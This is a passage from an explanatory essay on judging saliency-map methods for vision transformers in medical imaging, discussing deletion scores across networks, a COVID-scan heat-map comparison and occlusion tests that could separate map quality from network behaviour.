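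### Whether the best method stays the best

Poolpol and colleagues tested one network on one task. Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, had compared Grad-CAM with gradient attention rollout on four transformers, using images of blood cells and breast ultrasound scans. They write that Grad-CAM did better on every network, but their own tables disagree. These are the deletion scores:

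| Network | Blood cells, Grad-CAM | Blood cells, rollout | Ultrasound, Grad-CAM | Ultrasound, rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| DeiT | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| DINO | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Swin | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

Gradient attention rollout performed best on ViT and Swin for both ultrasound and blood cell images. Grad-CAM had better insertion scores on all four networks for ultrasound, but not for blood cells. A hospital therefore cannot assume that the best method for one network will be best for another.

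Barekatain and Glocker also conclude that DINO is the easiest network to explain, because Grad-CAM scored best on it. They suggest considering this when choosing a network, although DINO classified 81% of the ultrasound scans correctly, compared with 90% for Swin. But the scores also depend on how each network reacts to missing pixels. If a network's confidence drops sharply after any small change, its deletion scores will be low even for a mediocre map. Comparing each score with that of a random pixel order on the same network would help separate the quality of the map from the network's sensitivity to missing pixels.

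In one of Barekatain and Glocker's examples, DINO labelled a benign lesion "malignant" with 79% confidence, and the Grad-CAM map marked the lesion. They suggest the network had responded to features such as asymmetry or irregular margins. The map cannot confirm this, just as the spoonbill map could not distinguish colour from shape.

### The COVID scan: map, metric or network?

AlRegib and Prabhushankar compare two heat maps of a COVID scan, one from Grad-CAM and one from Causal-CAM, their own method for separating important features from context. Both maps missed the diseased region, which is circled in red on the scan. They multiplied the scan by each map, which darkens whatever the map does not mark, and ran the network again. The network classified both masked scans correctly but was more confident with the Causal-CAM version. Causal-CAM also did better on the deletion and insertion tests.

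Causal-CAM's better scores may be justified, as map A's were in the example with the hospital label. The metrics would be misleading only if someone used them to judge whether the network's reasoning was medically sound.

AlRegib and Prabhushankar's conclusion that the network had learned the wrong features is plausible. The network still recognised COVID after the masks had darkened the circled region, so it could reach the label without that region. But this does not prove that it ignored the region in the full scan, because it may have used several signs of disease, any one of which was enough. The masks may also have influenced the result, since a network with few classes might label many strange, mostly dark images "COVID". Applying the same masks to scans of healthy people could test this.

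A more direct test would cover the circled region and the highlighted region in turn:

| Covering the circled region | Covering the highlighted region | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large fall in probability | Little change | The map is wrong |
| Little change | Large fall | The map is right, and the network relies on something else |
| Large fall | Large fall | The network uses both regions, and the map is incomplete |
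| Little change | Little change | Either region is enough, or the network uses neither |

Covering both regions together would distinguish the last two possibilities. All these results would still depend on the replacement pixels, so it would be wise to repeat the test with more than one kind.
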